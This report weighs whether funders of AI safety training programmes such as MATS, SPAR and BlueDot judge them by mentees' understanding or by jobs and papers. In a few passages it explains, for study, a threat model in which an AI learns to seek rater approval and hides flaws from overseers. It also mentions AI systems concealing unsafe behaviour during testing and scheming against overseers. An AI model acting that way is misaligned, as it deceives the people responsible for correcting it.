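# Should funders of AI safety training judge programmes by what mentees understand or by jobs and papers?

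## What field-building grants pay for and how funders judge them

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. A few dozen people worked on such risks full time in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide attributes some of this growth to public interest in AI and much of it to field-building, which is work that adds people, skills and institutions to a research field instead of doing the research itself. Field-builders run university groups, conferences, shared offices, advice services and programmes that train newcomers, and philanthropic funders pay for them.

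A funder who has paid for a training programme must decide whether it worked. The easy evidence is verifiable outcomes, which are results an outsider can check without judging their quality, such as a former participant taking a job at a safety organisation or a conference accepting a paper. But a person can take the job and write the paper without clearly understanding why AI might be dangerous or whether the paper reduces the danger. People in the field disagree about how much this matters and whether a funder could do anything about it.

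### Courses, part-time mentorship and fellowships

Courses are the lightest form of training. BlueDot Impact, which started in 2021, teaches AI safety and AI governance online. 80,000 Hours reports that it has a staff of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in the field. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a more demanding course that brings about 30 people together for around five weeks to practise the programming needed for safety research on machine-learning systems.

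Mentorship programmes put newcomers to work on a research project under somebody experienced. SPAR does this part-time and remotely. Kairos, which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round in 2026, after receiving 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is full-time and lasts about three months, mostly in Berkeley, California. It began as a side project of some Stanford students, with five people in its first cohort. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits between 4 and 7 per cent of applicants. This report uses "mentee" for anyone these programmes train, whether the programme's own term is fellow, scholar or participant.

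The cost of training one mentee is harder to establish. A full-time fellowship pays for stipends, office space and computing, whereas a remote one mostly pays for staff. Kairos designed SPAR to have a low marginal cost per mentee and now wants to stop economising on things like computing. Figures for total funding are easier to find. BlueDot has raised $35 million. Kairos has $50 million to spend across all its programmes over two years. AI Safety Camp, an older programme, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. An outside evaluator audited 17 programmes in 2026 and found that one had published its full cost per outcome.

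These programmes now train many people relative to the size of the field. Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will go through training in 2026, along with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. Some people go through two or three programmes, so the number of new researchers will be smaller. But the whole field employed somewhere over a thousand people in 2025, so it seems unlikely that everyone who finishes a fellowship will find a job in it.

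### What "understanding" covers

From here on, "understanding" means conceptual understanding, which is the ability to explain, without appealing to authority, how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, why preventing it is hard, and what a given piece of research would change. A person can have some parts of this ability without the others.

One of them is a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. For example, a company trains a system by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. When approval and good work diverge, the system learns to seek approval. The company then has it build and test its successor, and the people in charge see only reports that look right to them. A mentee who can lay out such a chain can also identify the link that a proposed experiment would break, or admit that it would break none. Informed people disagree about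 whether this particular chain is likely.

Research strategy means choosing which problems to work on and when to drop them, and having reasons for those choices. A mentee may be able to describe a disaster in convincing detail and still have no idea what to work on next. Some good engineers pick tractable experiments and abandon them at the right moment, but they work within a line of research that a mentor chose and could not explain how it relates to any catastrophe.

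Another kind of knowledge is knowing what other researchers believe about the problem and where they disagree. Mentees can get this by reading, and it is easily mistaken for the other kinds. A mentee who defends a project by saying that a famous researcher thinks it important has shown knowledge of that researcher's view and nothing else, which is why the definition above rules out appeals to authority. The knowledge is still worth having, because without it a newcomer repeats work that others have already abandoned and cannot tell whose objections the project has to answer.

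### Admission, evaluation and renewal

A programme could apply a standard of understanding at several points, starting with the selection of mentees. MATS has used something similar. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, once described its ideal applicant as someone with technical research experience, a strong motivation to reduce catastrophic risk, and a grasp of the alignment research field equivalent to finishing AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Under the division above, the last of Kidd's criteria mostly concerns knowledge of other people's work, so an applicant could meet it with a borrowed threat model and no research strategy.

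A funder can also look at what mentees understand when a programme ends, but this may reflect whom the programme selected rather than what it taught. If every graduate of a fellowship can explain the problem very well, but all of them could do so on arrival, the fellowship has selected well, which is some use to employers, but it hasn't taught its fellows to explain the problem. The funder wants to know the programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

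The same difficulty affects jobs. 80,000 Hours reasons that if BlueDot's courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people now in full-time roles just 10 per cent more likely to enter the field, that would equal full responsibility for nearly 100 careers. The 10 per cent is an illustration and isn't based on any measurement. Measuring it would require a comparison group, and the obvious one is near-miss applicants, who scored just below a programme's admission line. SPAR gets thousands of applications a round, so it must have many near-miss applicants.

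A funder's standard affects the programme itself when its grant comes up for renewal. Besides renewing or refusing, the grantmaker can ask for a budget that expands one activity and shrinks another, or make the second half of a grant conditional on milestones. If understanding were a core criterion, one that can decide a grant by itself, a programme that placed all its mentees in good jobs could still lose its funding because they couldn't explain what the jobs were for. If understanding were one consideration among many, it would rarely outweigh a strong placement record. A funder could, without contradiction, want understanding tested at admission but think it a poor basis for renewal, or the reverse.

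### What the main funders have published

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its capacity-building team had 11 staff in 2026 and had given over $150 million in the previous year. The team's open call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers programmes that "teach relevant skills or understanding", offer mentorship or professional connections, or provide career opportunities. A programme may therefore qualify either by teaching people to understand the problem or by introducing them to employers. Examples include past grants to BlueDot and MATS.

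Applicants under this call describe themselves, their organisation and the activities they want funded, and Coefficient Giving expects to decide most cases within three months. The call has no scoring scheme or list of required outcomes. The closest it comes to a measure of success is its description of capacity-building, which includes "increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems".

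Coefficient Giving has been more explicit about AI governance, the part of the field concerned with laws, standards and institutions. It also opened its governance call to training and mentorship programmes, and it published six considerations for such grants, including the applicant's track record, the applicant's strategic judgement and the cost-effectiveness of the budget. Staff weigh these "holistically". The considerations cover the strategic judgement of the people who run the project but not whether their mentees acquire any, so a grantmaker would have to think of that unprompted.

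The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a far smaller scale. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. One fund manager studied each application and scored it between −5 and +5, and others might add their own scores. The fund paid if the average cleared a threshold, which moved over the years between 2.0 and 2.9. The managers had no common rubric for choosing a score. To give donors some sense of its standard, the fund published fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Its departing chair nevertheless conceded, in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, that the wider community had "fairly little insight" into how it operated.

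That fund is now closing. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* that they had decided to step back. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, has opened a Transformative AI Fund with a new team and about $1 million in initial funding. EA Funds expects the new fund's grants to stay mostly below $150,000. It also expects most of them to achieve little or nothing, while an occasional great success makes up for them. On that view, a programme's average placement rate should matter less than whether it ever produced one remarkable researcher or founder. EA Funds promises quarterly reports on what the new fund pays for and why, which would be more than the old fund offered. Giving What We Can, which assesses grantmakers for donors, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it does not think it can rely on its evaluation of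 the old fund to judge the new one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and leaves the judging to a panel of evaluators called recommenders. Twelve served in 2025, nine of them under their own names, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund says recommenders enter their evaluations into a simulation of the grant round, discuss them and revise them, while the funder decides how much to defer to each recommender. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million across all its rounds, some of which concern climate change or animal welfare. It published Tallinn's priorities as guidance and told returning applicants to expect new recommenders who "may have different opinions". Panels could therefore differ widely from year to year in how much they value what mentees understand,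 and a programme would have no way of knowing in advance.

### Whether money follows placements

The best evidence that funders count jobs and papers comes from a neighbouring grant programme. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes about $13 million in grants to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers, chosen from 474 applications. The most common grants went to fellowships and to career-advice groups with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Staff judged these by how many career transitions each could bring about per unit of budget, and compared the result with a fixed bar.

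But those grants come from a different team than the one that funds MATS and SPAR. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) describes a fund for effective giving and careers that has its own staff and aims, and much of its money goes to global health. The transitions were also forecasts, based on staff estimates of what each applicant could achieve. The staff found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked what they had achieved, and were "considering an internal project" to set clearer standards. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, had written nearly the same thing after an earlier call for proposals, so the project appears to have made little progress in between.

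The evidence for AI safety itself is more indirect. In 2020 and 2023 the capacity-building team surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, partly to evaluate its own grants. It asked what had shaped their careers, and in 2023 about 60 per cent of the 329 respondents named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their four main influences. Because such a survey starts with people already in or close to the field and traces what helped them, it is designed to detect effects on careers. It would hardly detect a programme that gave its mentees a much better grasp of the problem but left them in the same jobs they would have had anyway. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has also described MATS as a successful small early grant, citing its report that over 80 per cent of alumni now work full time in AI safety and security.

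When Kairos announced in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had committed $50 million to it, it mentioned a "shallow retrospective" that had identified around 80 people who took full-time roles in core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes. Staff assembled all their historical data, had an AI agent search for former participants now in the field, and then checked each person by hand, counting only organisations that met a fairly strict definition of safety work. Kairos calls the figure conservative. It relies on two kinds of evidence for its counterfactual effect: surveys before and after its programmes, and many of the 80 having had no contact with any other field-building organisation.

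Some critics have written as though the $50 million rested on this exercise. Kairos draws no such connection. It thanks Coefficient Giving for pushing it to be ambitious and for substantially shaping the strategy behind its new plans, and a large part of those plans concerns things that the retrospective could not have covered, such as an incubator for new organisations. This reads more like a bet on a team than like payment for 80 placements, though the funder's actual reasons are not public. In the discussion below Kairos's announcement, one reader guessed that the organisation was overestimating how clear its success criteria were in all these new areas. Another, who runs a university group and does not work for Kairos, replied to a different critic that its staff help people judge how their work affects the world, and aim at more than getting people to "output mech interp papers". (Mechanistic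 interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is a popular first topic for new researchers.)

Applicants whom the large funders have turned down complain that grantmakers decide by informal judgement, without a written scoring rubric, and send rejections without scores or benchmarks. One advocacy group in Washington learned that its counterfactual impact had not cleared an especially high bar, but never learned what that bar was. When its director asked a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund about formal criteria, the manager answered that no functioning fund in the world had them. The complaint comes from rejected applicants, and because it concerns governance and advocacy grants, it applies to training programmes only by analogy. Still, it is consistent with how little the funders have published about training.

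If the complaint is right, it is evidence against the premise that funders consistently reward verifiable outcomes. The ones complaining want funders to count more things, such as meetings held, papers written or laws influenced per dollar. But some of the informality is deliberate. One grantmaker defended the lack of explicit targets by arguing that grantees would inflate whatever the funder counted, a worry known as Goodhart's law.

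Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but has never shared them publicly. He leads an organisation that depends on this funder, so he may be inclined to think well of its methods, but he is also better placed than most to know that the investigations took place. Outsiders cannot tell what the investigations measured. The investigators may have asked alumni to explain their threat models, or they may have carefully counted jobs.

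Coefficient Giving publicly cites careers when explaining what its field-building money has achieved, and one of its teams has explicitly used career transitions as a measure. But no funder has published a rule tying an AI safety training programme's funding to its placements. A programme director seeking renewal therefore has to guess how the programme will be judged, and Coefficient Giving's public statements point toward careers.

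### Employers, mentors and mentees

A proxy is something people measure because they cannot directly measure what matters. Funders are only one source of pressure to use proxies, and for some proxies they are probably not the main one.

Coefficient Giving does not ask for papers in its capacity-building call or in its account of the careers grants. Employers are a more likely source of pressure to publish. An 80,000 Hours guide reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer is looking for, and those few tend to receive several offers. An employer with that many applications can take in a published paper quickly. The same guide warns prospective field-builders that their work will give them little to show in a portfolio and will not lead to the opportunities that published research does. A mentee who reads this advice has a reason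 to want a paper, whatever the fellowship's funder thinks.

Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) reports that applications to be a MATS fellow grow by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications to be a mentor by 2.2, while the amount of research talent at work grows by only 1.25. If those rates are roughly right, each cohort of applicants faces more competition than the last and has a greater need for results to show.

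Mentors can help or hinder a mentee's grasp of research strategy. They have their own projects and a few months of the mentee's labour, and Kidd has said that one former MATS mentor seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar. Such an arrangement can produce a paper without the mentee having to ask why it is worth writing. But Kidd has also argued that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship, including what he calls "illegible knowledge transfer" from a scarce group of mentors. If he is right, newcomers also get their sense of research strategy from mentors, and hardly any of it would appear in a list of jobs and publications.

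Funders bear more responsibility for the emphasis on jobs, since Coefficient Giving itself describes careers as the goal, but the programmes need little pushing. Kidd says the main purpose of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. For someone who holds that view, a placement is much of the goal and hardly a proxy. But a funder who wants less risk from AI, and takes the number of people working on the problem as a sign of it, is using placements as a proxy.

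Nobody seems to have measured how much of the pressure comes from each of these parties, so any estimate has to be inferred from their incentives. Those incentives suggest that a funder could change what programmes report about jobs, and to some extent what they teach, by changing what it asks for when a grant comes up for renewal. It has less influence over the demand for papers, because mentees will keep wanting them for as long as employers use them to choose among applicants.

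## The case for judging programmes by jobs, papers and mentors' ratings

Much of the public defence of the usual measures comes from replies that Kidd, the MATS co-director, wrote to comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, which argues that the field gives too little status to people who start organisations. Oliver Habryka, who has long experience of judging applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, commented that the quality of MATS participants had obviously fallen, and Kidd replied with admission rates, test scores and placements. Kidd declares a conflict of interest and admits that he has less evidence for the post than he would like. He never argues that a funder should ignore what mentees understand, so a full case for judging by outcomes needs arguments from elsewhere as well as his replies.

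### The MATS figures

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage of the application. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and 27 per cent of those who applied for winter 2026. Kidd also reported consistent rises in placements, in mentors' ratings of mentees and in scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. The acceptance rate is the weakest evidence of these, because it would also fall if many poor candidates applied. When a commenter objected to it, Kidd replied that he had never meant it as evidence on its own.

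The fall may since have stopped. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, or 5.5 per cent. The analysis is unsigned, apparently machine-written and hosted outside MATS's website, so its figures can be trusted only provisionally.

In its call for autumn 2026, MATS reported more than 500 people trained, over 200 papers and over 12,300 citations, up from 446 people, over 150 papers and over 7,400 citations in its call for summer 2026. In the autumn call, the familiar figure of 80 per cent of alumni working in AI safety or security covers only those who finished before 2025, 10 per cent of whom have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. Leaving out later cohorts gives people time to find work, but the 80 per cent then doesn't describe the mentees funders have paid for most recently.

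Kidd estimates that about 2 per cent of alumni work at the leading companies on making AI more powerful. This figure does not cover such work at other companies. A further 22 per cent do safety work at for-profit companies. Some critics call this kind of work safetywashing, meaning research that mostly makes a company look responsible. Kidd considers the concern valid, but on balance he disagrees.

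### What employers and mentors can see

An employer who hires a former mentee has to pay and supervise them, so has a strong reason to find out whether they are any good, while a funder reading a renewal application has probably never met the mentee.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many of their organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers, which made a bad hire more damaging. They put the most trust in having worked with a candidate themselves, or in an endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they knew. They gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. If that is right, a job offer often reflects months of observation by somebody competent, and a funder who counts placements collects many such judgements with little effort. Papers look like a poorer measure, though one may still get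 an unknown applicant noticed. MATS has an interest in finding that employers value fellowships, and it describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

Mentors watch their mentees' research for about three months. An outsider can check what rating a mentor gave but not whether the mentee deserved it, so a rating isn't strictly a verifiable outcome. The ratings mentors gave MATS after the winter 2023–24 programme were forecasts of papers, jobs and start-ups. Mentors said that 77 per cent of the mentees they evaluated could publish a paper at a top conference, 41 per cent could get an offer from an AI safety team, and 16 per cent could found a new safety organisation within a year.

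The later forms seem to have asked for more. According to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, from the same unsigned set of analyses, mentors rated domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A funder who relies on mentors would then already be getting a judgement of understanding from someone much better placed to make it than a grantmaker. But the four scores mostly rise and fall together, and a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation. A mentor who is pleased with someone's experiments probably also rates their knowledge of AI safety more highly, so these ratings would not reliably identify a good experimenter who doesn't understand what the experiments are for.

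The same data only weakly support Kidd's claim that ratings have risen. The average rating out of ten was 7.20 in the sixth cohort, 7.34 in the seventh, 7.16 in the eighth and 7.52 in the ninth. Only the ninth cohort's average is a clear improvement, and that cohort began after Kidd wrote. He may have had earlier cohorts in mind.

Rising CodeSignal scores are even weaker evidence. Across three cohorts, *MATS fellow selection* found that the scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because applicants with low scores rarely got in and so rarely received a rating. Still, the result suggests that mentors notice something about a researcher that a coding test doesn't measure, as people who trust mentors would predict.

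Funders who rely on mentors' judgement also rely on whoever chose the mentors. MATS has asked expert advisors to rate prospective mentors out of ten, with cut-offs at five and seven, and has given special attention to specialists' ratings when filling neglected research areas. Kidd says he defers a great deal to a committee of experts and concedes that his choice of its members introduces some bias. He tries to limit that bias by appointing people who disagree with one another and by picking some mentors for diversity.

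### Protection from a funder's taste

Jobs and papers are evidence a programme can show to a funder who does not share its outlook. Suppose people no grantmaker knows run a programme far from Berkeley, and 12 of their 20 mentees take jobs in AI safety. Anyone can confirm those jobs. The organisers would find it much harder to persuade a grantmaker that their mentees reason well about AI, and the grantmaker would probably believe this more readily of a programme run by friends.

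Such friendships are common. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings in a few cities. The article warns that people in such a setting may mistake groupthink for truth, but it gives no example of a grant decided by friendship. Still, a programme that lost its grant because its mentees seemed shallow would find it even harder to contest the decision than one that lost its grant for placing too few of them in jobs.

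Selectors can also be wrong about people they have met. Yale EA's organisers interviewed and scored applicants to their introductory fellowship, but after two years they had found no evidence that the scores worked. This is only suggestive for AI safety, because their comparison left out rejected applicants and the course covered effective altruism in general. A funder assessing mentees at second hand would have less information than the Yale organisers had.

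Counts can be wrong too, but other people can correct them, whereas nobody can correct a grantmaker's private impression of how well mentees think in the same way. In its analysis of alumni careers, MATS first listed five people as working or interning on AI capabilities. It later published an erratum because two of them had not completed the programme in the period under study. Two of the remaining three had answered the survey too late to be included in the statistics, but MATS disclosed them anyway.

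The strongest reason to distrust a funder's test is that informed people disagree about the answers. An examiner who asks why catastrophe is hard to prevent has to decide which answers are good, and will tend to find their own view the most convincing. Programmes would soon learn that view and teach it. MATS may already have used something close to a test of agreement. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, another of the unsigned analyses, describes a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering. An applicant with an unusual ranking would score badly even if they had excellent reasons for it. A better examiner would ask for the reasons and give high marks to some answers they thought mistaken, though it is unclear how often examiners manage this.

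Employers also hire people who share their opinions, but there are many employers, and they disagree. A mentee whose views one employer rejects can apply to another, whereas a programme that fails Coefficient Giving's test cannot easily find another funder to replace it.

### Papers and outside critics

A paper can attract criticism from people with no ties to the programme. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field, told Transformer that many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability avoid mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. The article also cites a paper on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper compares current research on scheming with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, and warns that people worried about AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. A mentee could explain a threat model perfectly and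 still make either mistake. Someone with a vivid threat model may even be more likely to think they see evidence for it.

Formal peer review is a slow way to get this criticism, and sometimes a poor one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. A major machine-learning conference has condemned reviewers who hand their work to ChatGPT. Most researchers first post a draft online, where critics can respond at once, so a funder who cares about scrutiny might count these drafts as well as accepted papers. But reviewers in machine learning mostly check whether the method is sound and seldom ask whether the result would make a catastrophe less likely, so a funder who counts papers is more likely to screen out bad science than irrelevant science.

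### Growth and the value of execution

Kidd would like the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years. At its present rate of 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, and a hundredfold 78%. He says the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Some people at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, share his enthusiasm. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a member of its staff argues that such work has been extremely impactful and still is. MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026 and added a track for founders and field-builders.

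If speed matters this much, a funder who insisted that every mentee understand the whole problem would turn away people who could be useful now. Kidd thinks many existing research agendas could absorb them. His examples include research on AI control (ways to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy) and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check). An engineer can build tools for either without an opinion on how a catastrophe would unfold, as long as somebody else has chosen the problem well. Kidd says more and more MATS mentors mainly want people who can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and he sees this as "a feature, not a bug". He also says many good mentors think newcomers can learn strategy on the job.

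Others worry that rapid growth would dilute the field. Kidd answers that funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high and, as a last resort, cut funding. He also expects a larger field to achieve more even if the average researcher is weaker.

These views explain his reply to Habryka's most damaging charge, that by the end of a recent programme half of the participants could not really say why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was false, based on his own experience with them. But he agreed that the average mentee now spends much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and called this a good thing. He said MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but mentees had shown much less interest in them than in its seminars, and he asked Habryka for better ideas.

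Neither man had measured what mentees could explain. A commenter who had attended the fourth and eighth cohorts said that some people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about the risk, but most were very concerned about it. That makes Habryka's "half" look too high, although a person can be very worried about AI and still explain the danger badly.

MATS's own interviews point to a weakness in the argument from growth. The organisations MATS interviewed could not take on many juniors, however capable, because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Training more good experimenters would not relieve that shortage for some years. The interviewees preferred people who could quickly run experiments within an established agenda, but they expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI took it over. Kidd also suspects that mentors will come to value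 strategic knowledge more, for the same reason. His case for execution is therefore strongest for the next few years, but a funder paying for a fellowship presumably hopes it will lead to a longer career.

### Measuring the same outcomes better

One can favour judging programmes by outcomes and still think the present figures are inadequate to settle whether a programme worked. MATS, the programme with the best-known placement rate, appears to take this position. *Impact Analyst* (2026), a MATS job advertisement, says that MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards research while its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst would track what happens to mentees and their research, and would estimate how much one more mentee or mentor adds, using counterfactual impact as the standard rather than "raw outcome counts".

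The analyst's salary alone makes doing this properly expensive. It is between $140,000 and $185,000, more than AI Safety Camp has spent in some years, so a funder who wanted evidence of the same quality from small programmes would have to pay for it or collect it centrally. Central collection would also make programmes comparable. Kidd has suggested tracking the alumni of several programmes over time. He would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less impact on research than the average MATS participant, though he acknowledges that other differences between the two groups might explain such a gap.

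Mentors' ratings could also improve. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted every mentor to fill in the same structured evaluation, because ordinary academic references are useless when "every professor says their students are brilliant". The form would cover qualities such as speed, independence and research taste, which means nearly the same thing as research strategy. Funders could read these forms too. But the form won't guarantee a separate judgement of each quality if mentors keep scoring from a single overall impression.

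MATS also wants its analyst to find out which of its past research bets were strong and which were weak. Counting papers and citations will not show this. Somebody who knows the field has to decide whether a line of work made AI any safer, and their judgement will depend on their threat model and taste in research, just as a grantmaker's would. But they can at least judge finished work, whereas a funder testing a mentee's understanding has to judge what the mentee might do with it.

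## The case for making understanding a core criterion

Critics of the training programmes have mostly complained about what the programmes teach, not about how funders judge them. Taken together, their complaints suggest an argument that a funder could act on:

1. AI safety has no settled methods, and its researchers get little feedback from reality on whether their work reduces the danger.
2. In such a field, a researcher who cannot say why a project matters cannot tell when to drop it.
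3. Training programmes can produce jobs and papers without giving anyone that ability.
4. Employers pay for execution, so funders are among the few who can reward understanding.

If all this is right, funders should perhaps make understanding a core criterion. This conclusion is an inference from what the critics say about programmes, since none of them puts the argument to funders in this form.

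### Settled methods and feedback

Dave Banerjee, who has given research feedback and career advice to many fellows in AI safety programmes, thinks AI safety is unusual and compares it with chemistry to explain why. A chemist can do good work without any theory of why chemistry matters, by finding out what is known, picking something that isn't, and running experiments on it. AI safety researchers are looking for the work that would most reduce the chance of catastrophe, and they still disagree about questions as basic as how hard alignment is.

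Feedback is poor partly because nobody can safely stage the event they want to prevent. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) contrasts alignment research with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Those designers have accident records and a good idea of how aircraft fail, which alignment researchers lack. An advanced AI system might also hide unsafe behaviour during testing, so even a good result is ambiguous.

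Navaie also read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent attempt to replicate, audit or attack its central claims. With so few papers and only one reader, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, which would still be low. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations, so the researchers were open about their uncertainty.

Even Kidd, whose figures make up much of the case for judging by outcomes, accepts a good part of this premise. Kidd has argued that an independent evaluator of AI safety work would need serious strategic expertise, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term and near-term proxies "might be highly misleading".

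The premise that researchers lack feedback applies mostly to the choice of problem and less to individual experiments. An engineer who builds a monitor for an untrustworthy AI system can plant some bad behaviour and count how often the monitor catches it. She soon learns whether the monitor works on the systems she has, but not whether it would work on a far more capable system or whether a catastrophe would involve the kind of behaviour she planted.

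Poor feedback also doesn't by itself show that mentees need to understand more. As a remedy, Navaie proposes a code of practice for research that emphasises independent verification and explicit accounts of uncertainty, with a scoring rubric that funders could apply. A funder could accept everything Navaie says and spend the money on replicating papers instead. Replication would only partly answer the critics, because it would make findings more reliable without showing whether they were worth having, but it would still compete with training for the same budget.

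### Knowing when to drop a project

Suppose a mentee has spent six weeks on a method for detecting when an AI model lies, and the method works only on small models. If she knows her mentor wanted it to catch a system that deceives its overseers, she can ask whether such a system would defeat the method anyway. A mentee who knows only that lie detection is a respected topic will probably carry on until she has enough for a paper.

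Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, thinks something like this happens to whole programmes. Commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that it is very hard to keep other people on the right problem, because they slip off to an easier one that turns out to be useless. He accused MATS of getting rid of nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that Gillen had two mentors in mind, that both did important research, and that MATS had offered to help them hire. Gillen confirmed this and said he didn't know the details. He had already added a note calling his comment a low-effort criticism without argument, and he later called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered. But he still thought MATS was responsible for choosing better problems than the field as a whole does, and he didn't accept deference to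 a committee as an excuse.

A better-documented case would help Gillen's argument, and mechanistic interpretability may be one. According to one observer, between a third and a half of the projects in the fifth MATS cohort were on this topic. The observer feared that MATS would keep sending the field strong engineers who could not judge how useful it was and simply trusted a particular group of senior researchers. MATS later moved away from the topic, which reassured the observer, though they did not know why it happened. Perhaps the mentees lost faith in their projects, but it seems likelier that whoever chose the mentors changed the mix. In that case a few people with good judgement made the correction without needing the mentees to.

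The main weakness of the premise is that a researcher who can't say why a project matters may work for somebody who can, and will drop the project when told to. Habryka doubts that mentors are reliable enough to defer to in this way. He says most of the MATS mentors whose research he thinks is good don't necessarily know what is most important for the field. Someone who defers to such a mentor will get sound advice about how to run an experiment but much less help in deciding whether to run it.

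Understanding can also lead a researcher to drop the wrong topic. In 2023 Roman Leventov, a software engineer who writes about AI safety, published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*. He asked MATS, then called SERI MATS, to teach much more philosophy of science, research methodology and research strategy. He had plainly thought about why research matters, and he could give reasons for every item on his list. One of the strategic mistakes he wanted the programme to correct was too much attention to large language models. He cited a prediction by Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher, that nobody would be using the current kind within five years. That deadline is 2028, but in late 2026 the leading AI systems are still built on large language models. A mentee who took Leventov's advice would have stopped studying the systems that now matter most.

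Some critics extend the premise from projects to jobs, expecting people who really understand the danger to be less willing to help make AI more powerful. That seems plausible, but a commenter who spent much of 2018 to 2020 recruiting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, described a discouraging case. The person this recruiter most clearly influenced was a workshop participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety and by the end reported deciding to work on it. A few months later the participant, who had presumably heard the arguments for the danger at some length, left a job outside machine learning to work on AI capabilities at OpenAI.

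Nobody seems to have checked whether researchers who can explain their threat models abandon weak projects sooner than those who can't. It is a reasonable guess that they do when they choose their own work, but doubtful when they work under close direction.

### What fellows can explain

Banerjee spoke one-to-one with roughly 75 fellows from five programmes: ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal. He came away thinking that a large fraction of people in such fellowships could not take somebody through a threat model step by step, predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question, or write down their own threat model and notice where they were relying on other people.

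Banerjee gives no figure for this fraction. The conversations were a mix of career advice, research feedback and casual talk, not tests, and some drifted towards questions such as how hard alignment is. Most of the fellows worked on governance, and he holds his view more firmly about them than about technical researchers. He also says the description fits him, so he may be projecting.

He blames four things:

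- Fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, which is hardly enough to get a project going, let alone to question the assumptions behind it.
- Fellows usually join a mentor's existing research agenda. To be a good mentee is to carry out a well-defined project, though Banerjee thinks a decent number of mentors let their fellows do more or less what they want.
- A paper or report helps with job applications, whereas it's hard to show an employer that one now has a subtler view of alignment.
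- Someone who has won a place on a selective programme about existential risk finds it very uncomfortable to tell a mentor that they don't know why the risk exists.

A funder might reduce time pressure by paying for longer fellowships. Embarrassment is harder to deal with, and it also affects Banerjee's evidence. He may have understated the problem if the most confused fellows keep quiet in conversations like his, or overstated it if the people who seek out such conversations are unusually unsure of themselves.

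Habryka's claim about half of MATS participants, which Kidd disputes, is just as informal. The participant who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts, and who partly agreed with Habryka, had the impression that most people in the eighth were very concerned. This was based on a poll in which a significant minority appeared to have pre-ordered a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the subject. Pre-ordering a book shows interest and perhaps worry, but it doesn't show that the buyer can explain the argument.

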